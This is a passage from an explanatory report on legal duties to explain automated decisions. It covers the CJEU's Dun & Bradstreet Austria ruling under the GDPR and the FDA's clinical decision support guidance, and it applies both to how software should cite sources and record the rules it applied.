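A different EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. The case that clarified this right began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, argued that trade secrets prevented it from explaining more.

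The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that the organisation responsible for an automated credit assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision and how, so simply sending her an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

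According to the CJEU's full judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose information including the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated with the same rule so that the customer could check her own. These disclosures resemble the third layer of the housing display, while the explanation the Court described is closer to a plain account of one decision.

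A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The Court also rejected national rules that generally exclude access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, but it applies more broadly than that wording suggests. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, notes that in an earlier case the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. The rule would probably not apply if a caseworker looked up a general deadline and made her own decision, but it probably would if the office automatically rejected late appeals using the system's deadline.

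A list of sources would almost certainly not be enough in that case, because P1 to P5 contain nothing about the tenant. A better explanation would be: "We received your appeal 33 days after you received the notice. The limit is 30 days. We would have accepted the appeal if it had arrived three days earlier." This gives the data behind the decision and shows what would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" also matter for citations. If the system had rejected the appeal under the old 21-day rule and then cited the 2025 amendment because the appeal was late under both, the citation would legally justify the decision but misstate how the system made it. The log would have to record the rule and dates the software used.

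### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether decision-support software is a medical device can depend on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. US law excludes decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other approaches that satisfy the law.

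The fourth criterion is that the software is intended to let professionals review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended users, patients and purpose;
- the medical information the software needs as input;
- a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
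- relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data.

A list of sources covers only part of this. The FDA wants sources to be available and identifiable, for example by a guideline's date or version. But in one of its examples, software that ranks cancer drugs also explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study, and gives the reasons for the ranking. A retrieval system that listed five papers without explaining why it chose them would fall well short of that example.

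The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion on reviewing the basis for a recommendation, because the professional is unlikely to have time to do so. Better citations would not help a tool that advises on emergency treatment meet this criterion. The law firm Covington reports in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but did not settle which decisions count as time-critical.

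Software that fails the criterion counts as a device and remains under the FDA's oversight, but failing does not make it illegal. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is also a device, however good its explanations are.

The FDA's advice on presentation fits a layered display. The agency recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, making further detail available, and avoiding information overload. It also says that developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the criterion. The physicians' results suggest that tests of a citation display should include wrong answers with convincing sources, because physicians failed to reject those most often.
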